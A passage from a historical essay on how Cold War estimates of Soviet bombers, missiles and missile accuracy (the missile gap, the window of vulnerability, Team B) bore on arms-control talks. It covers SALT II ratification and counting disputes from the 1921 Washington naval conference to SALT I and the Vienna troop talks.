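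With so little to count, the analysts estimated what Soviet leaders would want. In the NIE of February 1960, they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably let the Soviet Union cripple the main American bomber bases. They judged that Soviet leaders would not pay for the crash programme this required, so they forecast a smaller force. The Air Force dissented because it thought the Soviet Union was seeking "decisive military superiority", which would take more missiles. The dispute over missile numbers was therefore about Soviet intentions.

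British analysts had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans but came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs. Neither country had evidence that could settle the question, so the difference came from their assumptions. Although the British were wrong for most of the period about the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, their better ICBM record suggests that the Americans could have projected fewer ICBMs from the evidence they already had.

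### How a projection became a belief

Most of the early NIEs described what the Soviet Union could build. Newspapers and senators compared that with what the United States had scheduled, which by 1961 was only 65 Atlas missiles. Greg Thielmann calls this a comparison of apples and oranges in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress that the figures now described what the Soviet Union would probably do. A year earlier, his predecessor had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson therefore called Dulles to a hearing to explain why the government had changed its "yardstick". As with the bombers in 1956, people who did not know why the estimate had fallen suspected political motives.

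Khrushchev encouraged the belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and he boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". His son Sergei recalled asking him why he exaggerated and being told that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. By June 1959 CIA analysts had accepted mass production as a fact.

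The Gaither report, which a committee of private citizens gave to Eisenhower on 7 November 1957, also caused alarm. Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians from attack. The committee went well beyond this. It warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground by 1959, and asked for a large increase in military spending. The report was secret, but the *Washington Post* published its main findings within weeks.

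Many users of the projections never learned that the agencies disagreed about them. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending NIEs to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, the research institute where many of the leading nuclear strategists worked. RAND's analysts then saw only the Air Force's figures, or the even higher figures from its bomber command. They thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and did not know that some agencies expected about 50.

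The press went further. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article the CIA kept in its files, repeated the columnist Joseph Alsop's forecasts that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs to the United States' 30 in 1960, and 1,500 to 130 in 1962. It mixed these forecasts with statements about the present, including that the Soviet ICBM had been operational in small numbers for a year.

John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. He said on television that October that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. But the United States had had operational ICBMs since September 1959 and, according to the Arms Control Association, never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the years of the supposed gap. As president, Kennedy asked for a study of where the idea had come from. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*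 describes a recording in which he suggested that the Eisenhower administration had promoted the idea, along with the generals and the Democrats.

In a 1968 CIA paper included in the 1970 file, Howard Stoertz concluded that the NIEs had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. He attributed the crisis to the surge in Soviet rocketry after 1957 and the public habit of comparing Soviet capabilities with American plans, which the NIEs themselves did not do. His distinction is fair, although the CIA had reason to judge its own work leniently and he wrote the paper for the director to use with a new administration. Sputnik would have frightened Americans even without the NIEs, but the NIEs gave them an official number to attach to the fear. Stoertz accepted that both defenders and critics of the administration had drawn on the NIEs in public.

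### What changed the estimate

The correction took about a year and drew on several sources. In August 1960 the secret Corona satellite programme returned its first film. That flight covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 missions combined, but in less detail. A flight in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and more flights followed in 1961. As the coverage spread, one suspected site after another turned out to have no missiles or to be at an early stage of construction.

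Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, was passing documents to the CIA and the British. In the spring of 1961 he told them that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force hardly existed. In response, Inlow admitted that the evidence for a large force "really hadn't been much". The CIA did not rely on Penkovsky's word alone, but there was also a technical reason to believe him. The first Soviet ICBM needed a huge amount of equipment at each site and used a supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. New missiles without these drawbacks began test flights early in 1961. Soviet leaders had evidently decided to build only a handful of the first type and wait for its successors, whereas every American projection had been based on wide deployment of the first type.

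In September 1961 a panel of outside experts concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 working launch pads. The National Intelligence Estimate of 21 September put the number at 10 to 25. Four days later Alsop, who had done as much as anyone to publicise the missile gap, reported the new figure in the *Washington Post*.

### The limits under discussion

The forecasts were clearly wrong, and influential people clearly believed them. It is still unclear whether anyone rejected arms limitation terms because of them.

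On 21 July 1955, eight days after the Aviation Day display, Eisenhower proposed what became known as Open Skies. The two countries would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The proposal limited no weapons, but it would have supplied a baseline and quickly exposed the error about the Bisons. Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. He also had a deception to hide if his air force had flown the same ten bombers past repeatedly at the display.

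At the disarmament talks in London in 1957, the powers discussed troop ceilings, a halt to nuclear tests, an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons, and zones open to aerial inspection. The Soviet Union wanted an unconditional halt to tests, but the Western governments would agree to one only if production of nuclear material also stopped, under inspection. The talks broke down in early September, about two months before any National Intelligence Estimate projected 500 Soviet missiles, so the missile gap cannot explain their failure. The written estimates still showed a bomber gap, but Eisenhower had known for a year that it was false.

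In January 1958, at the height of the alarm over Sputnik, Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposing that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes. He referred explicitly to the testing of long-range missiles and said that the time to stop was now. The Soviet government replied that it would discuss this only together with the removal of American bases abroad. The side that expected to fall behind had offered to stop, as the freeze condition in the previous section predicts. The Gaither report similarly noted, in its timetable of the coming years, that the present could be the best time to negotiate because the American position might never be so strong again.

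Ten governments met in Geneva in November 1958 to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The Western delegations wanted to discuss ways of observing missiles and bombers. The Soviet side wanted to combine this with troop cuts and restrictions on nuclear weapons in Germany, and after six weeks the two sides had not agreed on an agenda. The Americans had wanted the conference partly because they feared Soviet missiles.

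The test ban is the most instructive case, because it eventually succeeded. Talks opened in October 1958, when American projections of Soviet missiles were near their peak, and both sides stopped testing while they negotiated. Eisenhower's scientific advisers favoured a ban partly because they thought American warheads were ahead and a ban would preserve that lead. American opponents argued mainly that the Soviet Union could hide underground explosions and that the United States needed new types of warhead. The two governments argued for years over how many inspections each would allow. They signed a treaty in August 1963, less than two years after the corrected NIE, but the timing is weak evidence that the error had stood in the way. They were still arguing about inspections that spring, and they reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for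 inspections.

### What the record says about refusals

In the CIA's histories of the period, officials often use the bomber and missile gap figures, but nobody uses them to argue against a treaty. The Air Force used them to ask for B-52s and ICBMs, its bomber command to justify dispersing its aircraft, and Democrats to attack Eisenhower. The best evidence that the gaps blocked agreement would be a memorandum in which an American official rejected a limit because of the projected Soviet lead. Other archives may hold one, and officials do not always write down their reasons, but its absence is striking in histories that describe so many other uses of the figures.

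Eisenhower was also unlikely to be misled. When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster traced it to false assumptions about factories, and Eisenhower saw no reason to believe in the new gap. In the Senate, however, Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Johnson and Kennedy all warned of a Soviet lead. A treaty limiting missiles would have needed votes from senators who agreed with them, and those senators might well have defeated it. No such treaty reached the Senate, because the Soviet government had not accepted the terms.

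The Soviet refusal to allow inspection explains much more of the record. It ended Open Skies, contributed to the failure of the London talks, and delayed the test ban until negotiators found a version that needed no inspectors. It also left the Americans guessing at Soviet forces, so the failed talks and the inflated figures had a common cause.

Hope for an arms control agreement helped prolong the error. At the height of the controversy, Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, leaving the United States without photographs that might have lowered the projections. Bird and Bird attribute the halt partly to Soviet complaints and partly to advisers who saw a chance to negotiate arms control and did not want to spoil it.

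The one way the missile gap may have prevented an agreement is through the U-2 flight of 1 May 1960. Parkinson and Potter hold that the controversy led directly to this flight, whose main targets included two suspected ICBM complexes. Soviet missiles brought the aircraft down, and two weeks later Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris at which the leaders had hoped to make progress on the test ban. The two sides had narrowed their differences that spring but had not agreed on the number of inspections. Eisenhower later told his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, that the affair had ruined his efforts to end the Cold War. His remark is evidence of a lost opportunity, but it does not show that the two sides would otherwise have concluded a treaty. On this account, the harm came from trying to establish how many missiles the Soviets had, and not from a government refusing terms because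 it believed a wrong estimate. If the United States had had a confident estimate in 1960, even a wrong one, it would have had less reason to send the aircraft.

### The freeze offer of 1964

Correcting the American error did not quickly lead to a limit on missiles, which suggests that the error had not been the obstacle. In January 1964, President Johnson, who had questioned Dulles sharply four years earlier, made the freeze offer described in the previous section. By then the United States knew that it had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union. The Soviet government rejected the offer because it was unwilling to accept either the inspections or the smaller force.

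The correction changed only American minds, because Soviet leaders had always known the true number. The Soviet Union had also been behind in 1958 and 1960, and was building better missiles in the hope of catching up. Its leaders would probably have refused a freeze then for the same reasons as in 1964, regardless of the NIEs. If anything, an accurate American estimate would have made Washington less anxious to propose one.

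The missile gap was still partly to blame for the refusal in 1964. Fear of Soviet missiles had helped to speed up the American programme, and the larger that programme grew, the less attractive a freeze became to the Soviet Union. By the time American intelligence corrected its estimate, the balance had moved further from anything the Soviet Union would sign. It is hard to say how much of the build-up was due to the error, because the Kennedy administration kept expanding its missile force well after September 1961. Interservice rivalry and the wish to negotiate from strength would have encouraged expansion even without a supposed gap.

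In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union did freeze their numbers of land-based ICBM launchers. By then the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States, so a freeze no longer meant accepting a smaller total, and satellites had made inspectors unnecessary.

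## Agreed counts with a disputed meaning: the window of vulnerability

The satellites that made the 1972 freeze possible also ended most arguments about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, because silos take a long time to dig and are easy to photograph. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) compared American estimates with Soviet documents and found that American intelligence had an accurate picture of the Soviet ICBM force by the late 1970s. The total fell only slightly, from 1,416 missiles in 1978 to 1,398 in 1980.

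SALT I had frozen the number of launchers but not the number of warheads, and both countries were replacing single-warhead missiles with ones that could send several warheads to separate targets. The United States did this first, and by the mid-1970s had about 2,200 warheads on its ICBMs. The Soviet Union began in 1974, and by 1979 had almost 500 of the new missiles, carrying more than 3,000 warheads. Whether those warheads could destroy American missiles in their silos depended mainly on their accuracy, which satellite photographs could not show.

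Negotiators had helped create this problem. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which reviewed American nuclear forces under the retired general Brent Scowcroft, explained that treaties limited launchers partly because satellites could count them. Limiting launchers gave the two sides an agreed count, but it also encouraged them to build big missiles with many warheads, whose effect was much harder to agree on.

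### The argument for a window

Many American strategists came to believe that the country was about to enter several years of unusual danger, which they called the "window of vulnerability". Their argument had three premises:

1. The Soviet Union would soon have enough accurate warheads to destroy nearly all American land-based missiles, using only part of its own force.
2. The president would then have no usable reply. American submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, and bombers would take hours to arrive. That left an attack on Soviet cities, which the Soviet Union could answer with its remaining missiles by destroying American ones.
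3. Soviet leaders would know this and could press harder in a crisis, so they would gain politically without firing anything.

The window would open in the early 1980s and close later in the decade, when new American missiles entered service. Lambeth (1975) made an early version of this argument for the RAND Corporation in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*. He thought the Soviet Union was nearly able to disarm the American Minuteman force while keeping a large reserve for coercion during the war.

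A government in that position thinks it is behind but expects to catch up by building, so under the freeze condition set out earlier it will refuse to stop. The window was a weaker argument against SALT II than against a freeze. The treaty, then under negotiation, allowed each side one new type of ICBM, so the United States could sign it and still build the MX, the large missile that was supposed to close the window.

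### How accuracy changes the result

The United States had 1,054 silos, of which 1,000 held Minuteman missiles and 54 held older Titans. Aiming two warheads at each would take 2,108. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads, so 210 of them could deliver 2,100. This explains a common claim of the time, which Podvig quotes, that the Soviet Union would need to fire only 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs to destroy about 90 per cent of the American force.

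Suppose that each warhead has a probability *p* of destroying its silo, and that the success of one does not affect the other. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, so the expected number of survivors is

1,054 × (1 − *p*)².

About 42 silos survive if *p* is 0.8, and about 169 if it is 0.6. These values are illustrative, but they show how a modest disagreement about accuracy and reliability can change the number of surviving silos fourfold.

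The disagreement about real missiles was larger than that. Analysts express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. For a standard bell-shaped spread of misses, a warhead's chance of landing within a distance *r* of the target is 1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²). Until 1985 American intelligence estimated the CEP of the SS-19, another of the new Soviet missiles, at 0.12 nautical miles (about 220 metres). It then raised the estimate to 0.21 nautical miles (about 390 metres).

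To see what that change does, suppose a warhead must land within 300 metres to destroy a silo and 85 per cent of missiles work.

| CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys its silo | Silos surviving, out of 1,054 |
|---|---|---|
| 220 metres | 0.62 | about 156 |
| 390 metres | 0.29 | about 537 |

The 300-metre figure is again illustrative, since the true distance depends on the warhead's power and the silo's strength. But with the same missiles, silos and number of warheads, the revised accuracy raises the share of the American force that survives from a seventh to about half.

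The formula also leaves out some of the attacker's problems. The first explosion might destroy or deflect the second warhead, an effect called fratricide. An unnoticed guidance error could make every warhead miss in the same direction, so the second would add little. Nobody had ever fired hundreds of missiles at once over the North Pole, and Soviet planners could not rehearse such an attack.

### The forces that the argument set aside

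Even a perfect attack on the silos would have left the American submarines at sea and the bombers that had taken off in time. A 1980 National Intelligence Estimate judged that either of these forces alone could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy's value. Believers in the window did not deny this. Their second premise was that a president would not dare to use the surviving forces. Soviet leaders would have had to stake their country on this guess about how one person would behave after two thousand nuclear explosions on American soil.

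The Scowcroft Commission also found that the Soviet Union would have difficulty destroying both the bombers on alert and the missile silos, because ICBMs take longer to arrive than missiles from submarines close to the American coast. If the Soviet Union timed both to explode together, American radars would detect the ICBMs in time for the bombers to escape. If it launched both at the same moment, the submarine missiles would explode at the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before the ICBMs reached the silos, and the president could launch the Minutemen without relying on a warning that might be false.

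Who was ahead depended on what one chose to count. The commission's figures for 1983 include these:

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,047 | nearly 1,400 |
| Warheads on ICBMs | about 2,150 | over 5,000 |
| Throw-weight of ICBMs | 1 | about 4 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 568 | 950 |
| Warheads on submarine-launched missiles | about 5,000 | almost 2,000 |
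| Bombers | about 330 | about 150 |

The Soviet Union was well ahead in launchers and in throw-weight, the total weight that a missile can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the equipment that releases them. Each side had roughly 7,000 warheads on land and at sea, not counting bombers, in which the United States led. The bomber totals depend on which aircraft are included. The American total includes about 60 smaller FB-111s, while the Soviet total leaves out the Backfire, whose range the two governments disputed.

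Paul Nitze, who had helped to write the Gaither report in 1957 and to negotiate SALT I, did most to promote a measure that showed the Soviet Union ahead. In 1976 he proposed comparing the two sides' "residual potential", the throw-weight that each would have left after an initial nuclear attack. This built the first premise of the window argument into the measure. If Soviet warheads were accurate and Soviet silos were strong, the United States would lose almost all its ICBMs and the Soviet Union would keep many. A 1978 American estimate projected that in 1988 about 670 of 1,250 Soviet silo missiles could survive a two-warhead attack, but only 17 of 1,000 American ones. Overestimating either the accuracy of Soviet warheads or the strength of Soviet silos would exaggerate the Soviet advantage.

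The Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that Nitze helped found in November 1976, carried the argument to the public. Its members held that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to strike first. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, changed his mind about what the numbers meant. In 1974 he had suggested that nuclear superiority was meaningless, but by 1979 he thought that American superiority had been valuable and that a coming Soviet superiority was dangerous (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). The Soviet force had grown in those five years, but his earlier position was that such growth would not matter.

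### Team B

The most famous dispute about Soviet strength in these years was hardly about numbers. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, complained that the National Intelligence Estimates underrated Soviet progress and proposed that a rival group analyse the same secret evidence. William Colby, then head of the CIA, put off the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

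Two of the three rival groups studied technical questions, and the third studied Soviet aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third group, which is the one usually called "Team B", and Nitze advised it. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that its members were experts known to take a more sombre view than the intelligence agencies. The members admitted that the twelve weeks they had were too short.

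Team B objected mainly to the NIEs' method. The estimates relied on "hard" data from satellites and listening posts, which showed what weapons the Soviet Union had but not why it wanted them. Team B argued that the analysts filled this gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Since Americans regarded nuclear war as suicide, the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders wanted only to deter it. Team B instead studied Russian history, Soviet military writing and the whole range of Soviet programmes. It concluded that Soviet leaders believed a nuclear war could be fought and won, wanted superiority in every branch of arms, and might pose their greatest short-term threat in about 1980 to 1983.

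Some of the criticism was fair. An analyst who leaves an adversary's aims unstated will still assume something about them, and the assumption may go unnoticed. But Team B's method could turn almost any evidence into a sign of aggression. Team B treated Soviet shelters and reinforced command posts as proof of a plan to fight and win, although a country that expected to be attacked would build them too.

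Team B also did not try to compare the two sides' forces. It described what the Soviet Union was striving for and expressly declined to judge the chances of success. Its report therefore could not show that the Soviet Union was ahead, although people who feared a Soviet lead could draw support from it.

The claim most damaging to arms limitation was that Soviet leaders saw the SALT talks as a way to compete more effectively, and would accept only limits that did not interfere with their aims. On this view, Soviet acceptance of a limit was itself a reason to suspect the terms, so the objection could not be resolved by better counts or inspection.

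### The case for the critics

The critics could point out that the agencies, after overestimating Soviet missiles before 1961, repeatedly underestimated them for much of the following decade. According to a 1964 NIE, there was no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American number of ICBMs. The NIEs did not forecast until 1968 that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States in ICBM launchers, which it then did.

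Senator Malcolm Wallop wrote in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) that the NIEs had first judged that the Soviet Union would not try to match the United States, then that it would not go far beyond it, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority. He objected to the longer-range forecasts, not to the short-range projections of launcher numbers, which he thought could "hardly help but be correct". Ten years of such forecasts gave senators good reason to distrust further reassuring estimates.

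In the same document, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of one-sided members. He argued that the purpose was to find out why the estimates had gone wrong, so it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 might have recruited people who had doubted the missile gap.

This record justified wider margins of error and more attention to pessimistic forecasts. It did not support any particular estimate of missile accuracy, because the earlier errors concerned how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. The agency that had underestimated the number of missiles in fact overestimated their accuracy.

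### What later checks found

The Senate committee judged that the membership of the group on Soviet aims had settled the result in advance and that leaks to newspapers had given a one-sided picture. Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. But the committee approved of outside review in principle and found the work of the two technical groups constructive. It did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union.

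One of those technical groups dealt with missile accuracy. In 1974 the agencies had put the CEP of the first Soviet multiple-warhead missiles at about 470 metres. After the rival analysis they generally used about 400. Podvig's Soviet documents give 650 to 700 metres for the two main types, so the outsiders had moved an estimate that already overstated Soviet accuracy further from the truth. The next versions, which the Soviet Union began testing in 1977, had a CEP of about 350 to 430 metres, whereas American intelligence estimated 220 to 280. The corrected American figure of 1985 for the SS-19 falls inside the Soviet range.

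American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. They thought some could withstand a pressure of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest were built for 1,500, and in 1979 about 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150. Podvig calculates that Soviet missiles in 1991 were barely as capable of destroying American silos as the agencies had believed they were ten years earlier. His accuracy figures come from one Soviet official's papers and are based on tests over a shorter distance than an attack on the United States would have covered. But missiles normally miss by more on longer flights, so adjusting for the distance is unlikely to support the American estimates.

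The Scowcroft Commission did not have these documents, and it is often remembered as having rejected the window of vulnerability more firmly than it did. In April 1983 it still thought that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all 1,047 American silos with part of its ICBM force. It also worried that an apparent Soviet lead would weaken the United States in a crisis. But it rejected judging the silos "in isolation" from submarines and bombers. President Reagan accepted its recommendation to place 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, which were supposed to be indefensible. The commission thus largely rejected the second premise and kept a milder form of the third, but it accepted the first, which Podvig's evidence shows was also false.

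The third premise depends on what Soviet leaders believed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* observed in 1981 that no Soviet authority could be cited in support of the window thesis. After the Cold War, American researchers interviewed former Soviet officials, and the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the high command understood how devastating a nuclear war would be. Americans had feared that their weak silos would tempt the Soviet Union to attack. According to the interviews, Soviet officers saw from satellite photographs that the silos were poorly protected and close together, and concluded that the missiles in them were meant for a first strike.

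Admirers of Team B still have a case on Soviet thinking, since Soviet military writing did discuss how to fight a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the group with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and holds that mirror-imaging still distorts American assessments. But Podvig found that the Soviet Union spent mainly on helping its missiles survive an attack, and that in 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have made them much more accurate. A government set on a first strike is unlikely to have given up that accuracy.

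### The fight over SALT II

President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It rested on equal ceilings that the two countries had agreed in 1974. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives these as 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The two governments had also exchanged figures for their own forces. With a treaty ready to ratify, a deal was within reach, a condition that the bomber gap and the missile gap could not meet.

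Ratification needed 67 votes if all 100 senators took part. The treaty was in trouble before any of the crises that people later blamed. In May, *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II* reported that the Republican leader, Howard Baker, and the Democrat Henry Jackson both predicted that the Senate would amend the treaty, which would almost certainly have meant long new negotiations. Jackson's position shows how much the choice of measure mattered. In 1972 he had persuaded Congress to ask for equal limits in the next treaty. SALT II set equal limits on launchers, but he objected that it let the Soviet Union keep its heavy missiles and its lead in throw-weight.

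Other senators had different concerns about the treaty. Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, worried about verification and raised it with Brezhnev in person that July (Brumage, *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*). He later supported the treaty. John Glenn doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet missile tests after losing two listening posts in the Iranian revolution. Sam Nunn wanted a commitment to higher military spending. George McGovern thought the treaty did too little, and the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979) reports that he made his vote conditional on a declaration about the next round of talks. Better information about the accuracy of Soviet missiles would not have addressed McGovern's or Glenn's objections.

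The order of events helps to separate the causes:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late August 1979 | American officials report a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba; the hearings stall |
| 4 November | Iranian militants take American diplomats hostage in Tehran |
| 9 November | The Foreign Relations Committee approves the treaty by 9 votes to 6 |
| 20 December | The Armed Services Committee adopts a hostile report by 10 votes to 0, with 7 abstentions |
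| Late December | Soviet forces invade Afghanistan |
| 3 January 1980 | Carter asks Byrd to delay the floor debate |

The Cuban brigade delayed the treaty by weeks when little time was left, although the troops turned out to have been there for years. The treaty still had a chance. On 26 October, Guidry (1979) reported in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* that Byrd was leaning towards a yes and that the floor vote was too close to call. The Foreign Relations Committee still voted five days after the hostage crisis began, though the crisis probably made senators less willing to be seen trusting a rival abroad.

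By then the timing also hurt the treaty's chances. *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* reported that the Senate was busy with a tax bill and that the Armed Services Committee wanted time to study military spending plans. A final vote would have come weeks or months into 1980, an election year.

The only overall count of votes for the treaty comes from an opponent, Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations and left in protest at the result. He recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that the treaty had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water" for months before the invasion of Afghanistan. His opposition gave him a strong reason to remember it that way, but the Armed Services Committee's vote partly supports his account. None of its 17 members voted against the hostile report when the committee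 voted days before the invasion.

The invasion made defeat certain, or at least gave Carter a reason to avoid a vote he might have lost. But the treaty was already short of votes in the autumn before it, partly because the fear of Soviet missiles gave opponents a military argument and led undecided senators to demand more for their votes. Carter had approved the MX shortly before the signing, and higher military budgets were the main thing he could offer senators such as Nunn. Because 34 votes were enough to block the treaty, this fear may well have decided the outcome.

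It is unclear whether the mistaken estimates kept the Senate from approving SALT II. If the agencies had published the correct accuracy figures in 1979, the treaty's opponents could no longer have claimed that 90 per cent of American ICBMs were in danger. They could still have cited the fourfold Soviet lead in throw-weight, the Soviet heavy missiles, and their doubts about Soviet motives and verification. Jackson had been making the throw-weight argument before the accuracy of the newest Soviet missiles became an issue. Correcting the estimate might have won over a few senators, but Rowny's count suggests that the treaty needed about twelve.

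### Limits without ratification

Reagan had attacked SALT II during the 1980 campaign, but when the two men met that November, Carter urged him to honour its terms, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified the treaty, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) records that both kept to it until 1986, shortly after it would have expired. Each accused the other of breaches, but the main limits held.

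An administration that believed in the window therefore kept to terms that its supporters had called intolerable. This was partly because the ceilings did not obstruct anything it planned to build in those years. Another reason was that SALT II stopped both sides from adding warheads to existing types of missile. Soviet designers had considered a version of the SS-18 with 38 warheads instead of ten, and the Soviet Union's 308 SS-18s would then have carried 11,704 warheads instead of 3,080. Podvig thinks the designers may have dropped the idea because it was impractical, regardless of the treaty. American planners could not know that, and anyone who took the threat to the silos seriously had a strong reason to want the limit kept.

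## Rival counts in negotiations: warships, missile submarines and troops

When Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, their governments agreed on how many missiles each side had, but negotiators often start without agreed figures. The parties disputed the starting figures at Washington in 1921, in SALT I, in the Vienna talks on troops in central Europe, and in the negotiations for the treaty on conventional forces that followed. All but the Vienna talks produced an agreement.

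### Battleships at Washington

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop for ten years and scrap 66 ships, 30 of them American. He wanted the limits to reflect each navy's existing strength, measured in tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). By the American reckoning this gave a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

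A ratio based on existing strength depends on whether unfinished ships count. The United States had fifteen capital ships under construction, some nearly ready and others barely begun. American naval experts counted each in proportion to the work done, so a ship that was 80 per cent complete added 80 per cent of its tonnage. The Japanese experts objected that an unfinished ship cannot fight, and their own calculation gave Japan a larger share.

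Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, instead of the 60 per cent that Hughes offered. Its naval planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would need to be 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet, and a recount of ships would not have changed that assumption. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just under the size needed to attack, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as large.

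Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 per cent in December. In return, the United States and Britain agreed, as Japan did, not to fortify most of their Pacific islands any further, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 per cent if it had to, because American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams.

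The remaining dispute about counting was over the *Mutsu*, which the United States listed among the unfinished ships to be scrapped but Japan insisted was already in service. The ship was also popular in Japan because schoolchildren had given money towards it. Japan eventually kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship. To restore the balance, the United States finished two more of its own ships and Britain built two new ones. The treaty, signed in February 1922, kept the 5:5:3 ratio, with limits of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan.

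The experts disagreed about whether the *Mutsu* was finished, but nobody doubted that it existed. Battleships were too conspicuous to hide, so all three governments could list the ships by name and were arguing over a rule for counting them. They could settle that rule by bargaining, offering another ship or an agreement to leave an island unfortified in return for a concession.

### Missile submarines in SALT I

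The 1972 freeze on land-based missiles barred both sides from starting new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July. Its text contains no totals, so the two governments did not have to agree on a baseline. American officials put the totals at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and Soviet officials did not confirm the Soviet figure. This did little harm, because a satellite could spot a new silo whether or not the governments agreed on the number of old ones.

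The Soviet delegation relied largely on American figures when discussing its own forces. Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, reportedly took an American aside and asked him not to reveal such information in front of the delegation's civilians.

The agreement had to specify numbers for submarine missile launchers because it allowed them to increase. The Soviet Union could have up to 950, but beyond a baseline of 740 it had to retire one older launcher for each new one. Reaching 950 therefore meant retiring 210 older launchers; with a baseline of 700, it would have meant retiring 250.

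The Soviet Union gained by exaggerating its strength. It claimed to have 48 modern missile submarines in service or under construction, but American intelligence could account for only slightly more than 40. Kissinger, who handled this part of the negotiation largely by himself, accepted 740 launchers, which critics thought too generous.

The concession gave away little, though. The final limit was 950 regardless of the baseline, and satellites could monitor compliance. Soviet shipyards were launching several submarines a year, so an inflated figure for 1972 would soon be accurate. At worst, the Soviet Union kept a few dozen obsolete missiles that it should have scrapped.

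### The SALT II data base

SALT II set equal ceilings that required cuts, so the two governments recorded how many launchers and bombers each had. The memorandum signed with the treaty in June 1979 lists 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 heavy bombers, a total of 2,504, compared with an American total of 2,283. To meet the limit of 2,250 that would apply from the end of 1981, the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle 254 and the United States 33.

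Soviet negotiators had long refused to state how many weapons their country had. When they supplied these figures, their chief negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, remarked that they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

The Americans learned almost nothing new, because the figures matched what satellites had already shown them. The benefit was legal, since once the Soviet Union had formally accepted the figure of 1,398, it could not explain away an extra silo by saying that the American count had been wrong from the start. The Soviet Union could also disclose the number relatively easily because the Americans already knew it. Opponents of SALT II attacked it on many grounds, but the number of launchers was not one of the main ones.

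### Troops in central Europe

Soldiers are much harder to count by satellite than missile silos. The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973 between twelve NATO members and the seven Warsaw Pact members. They covered forces in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

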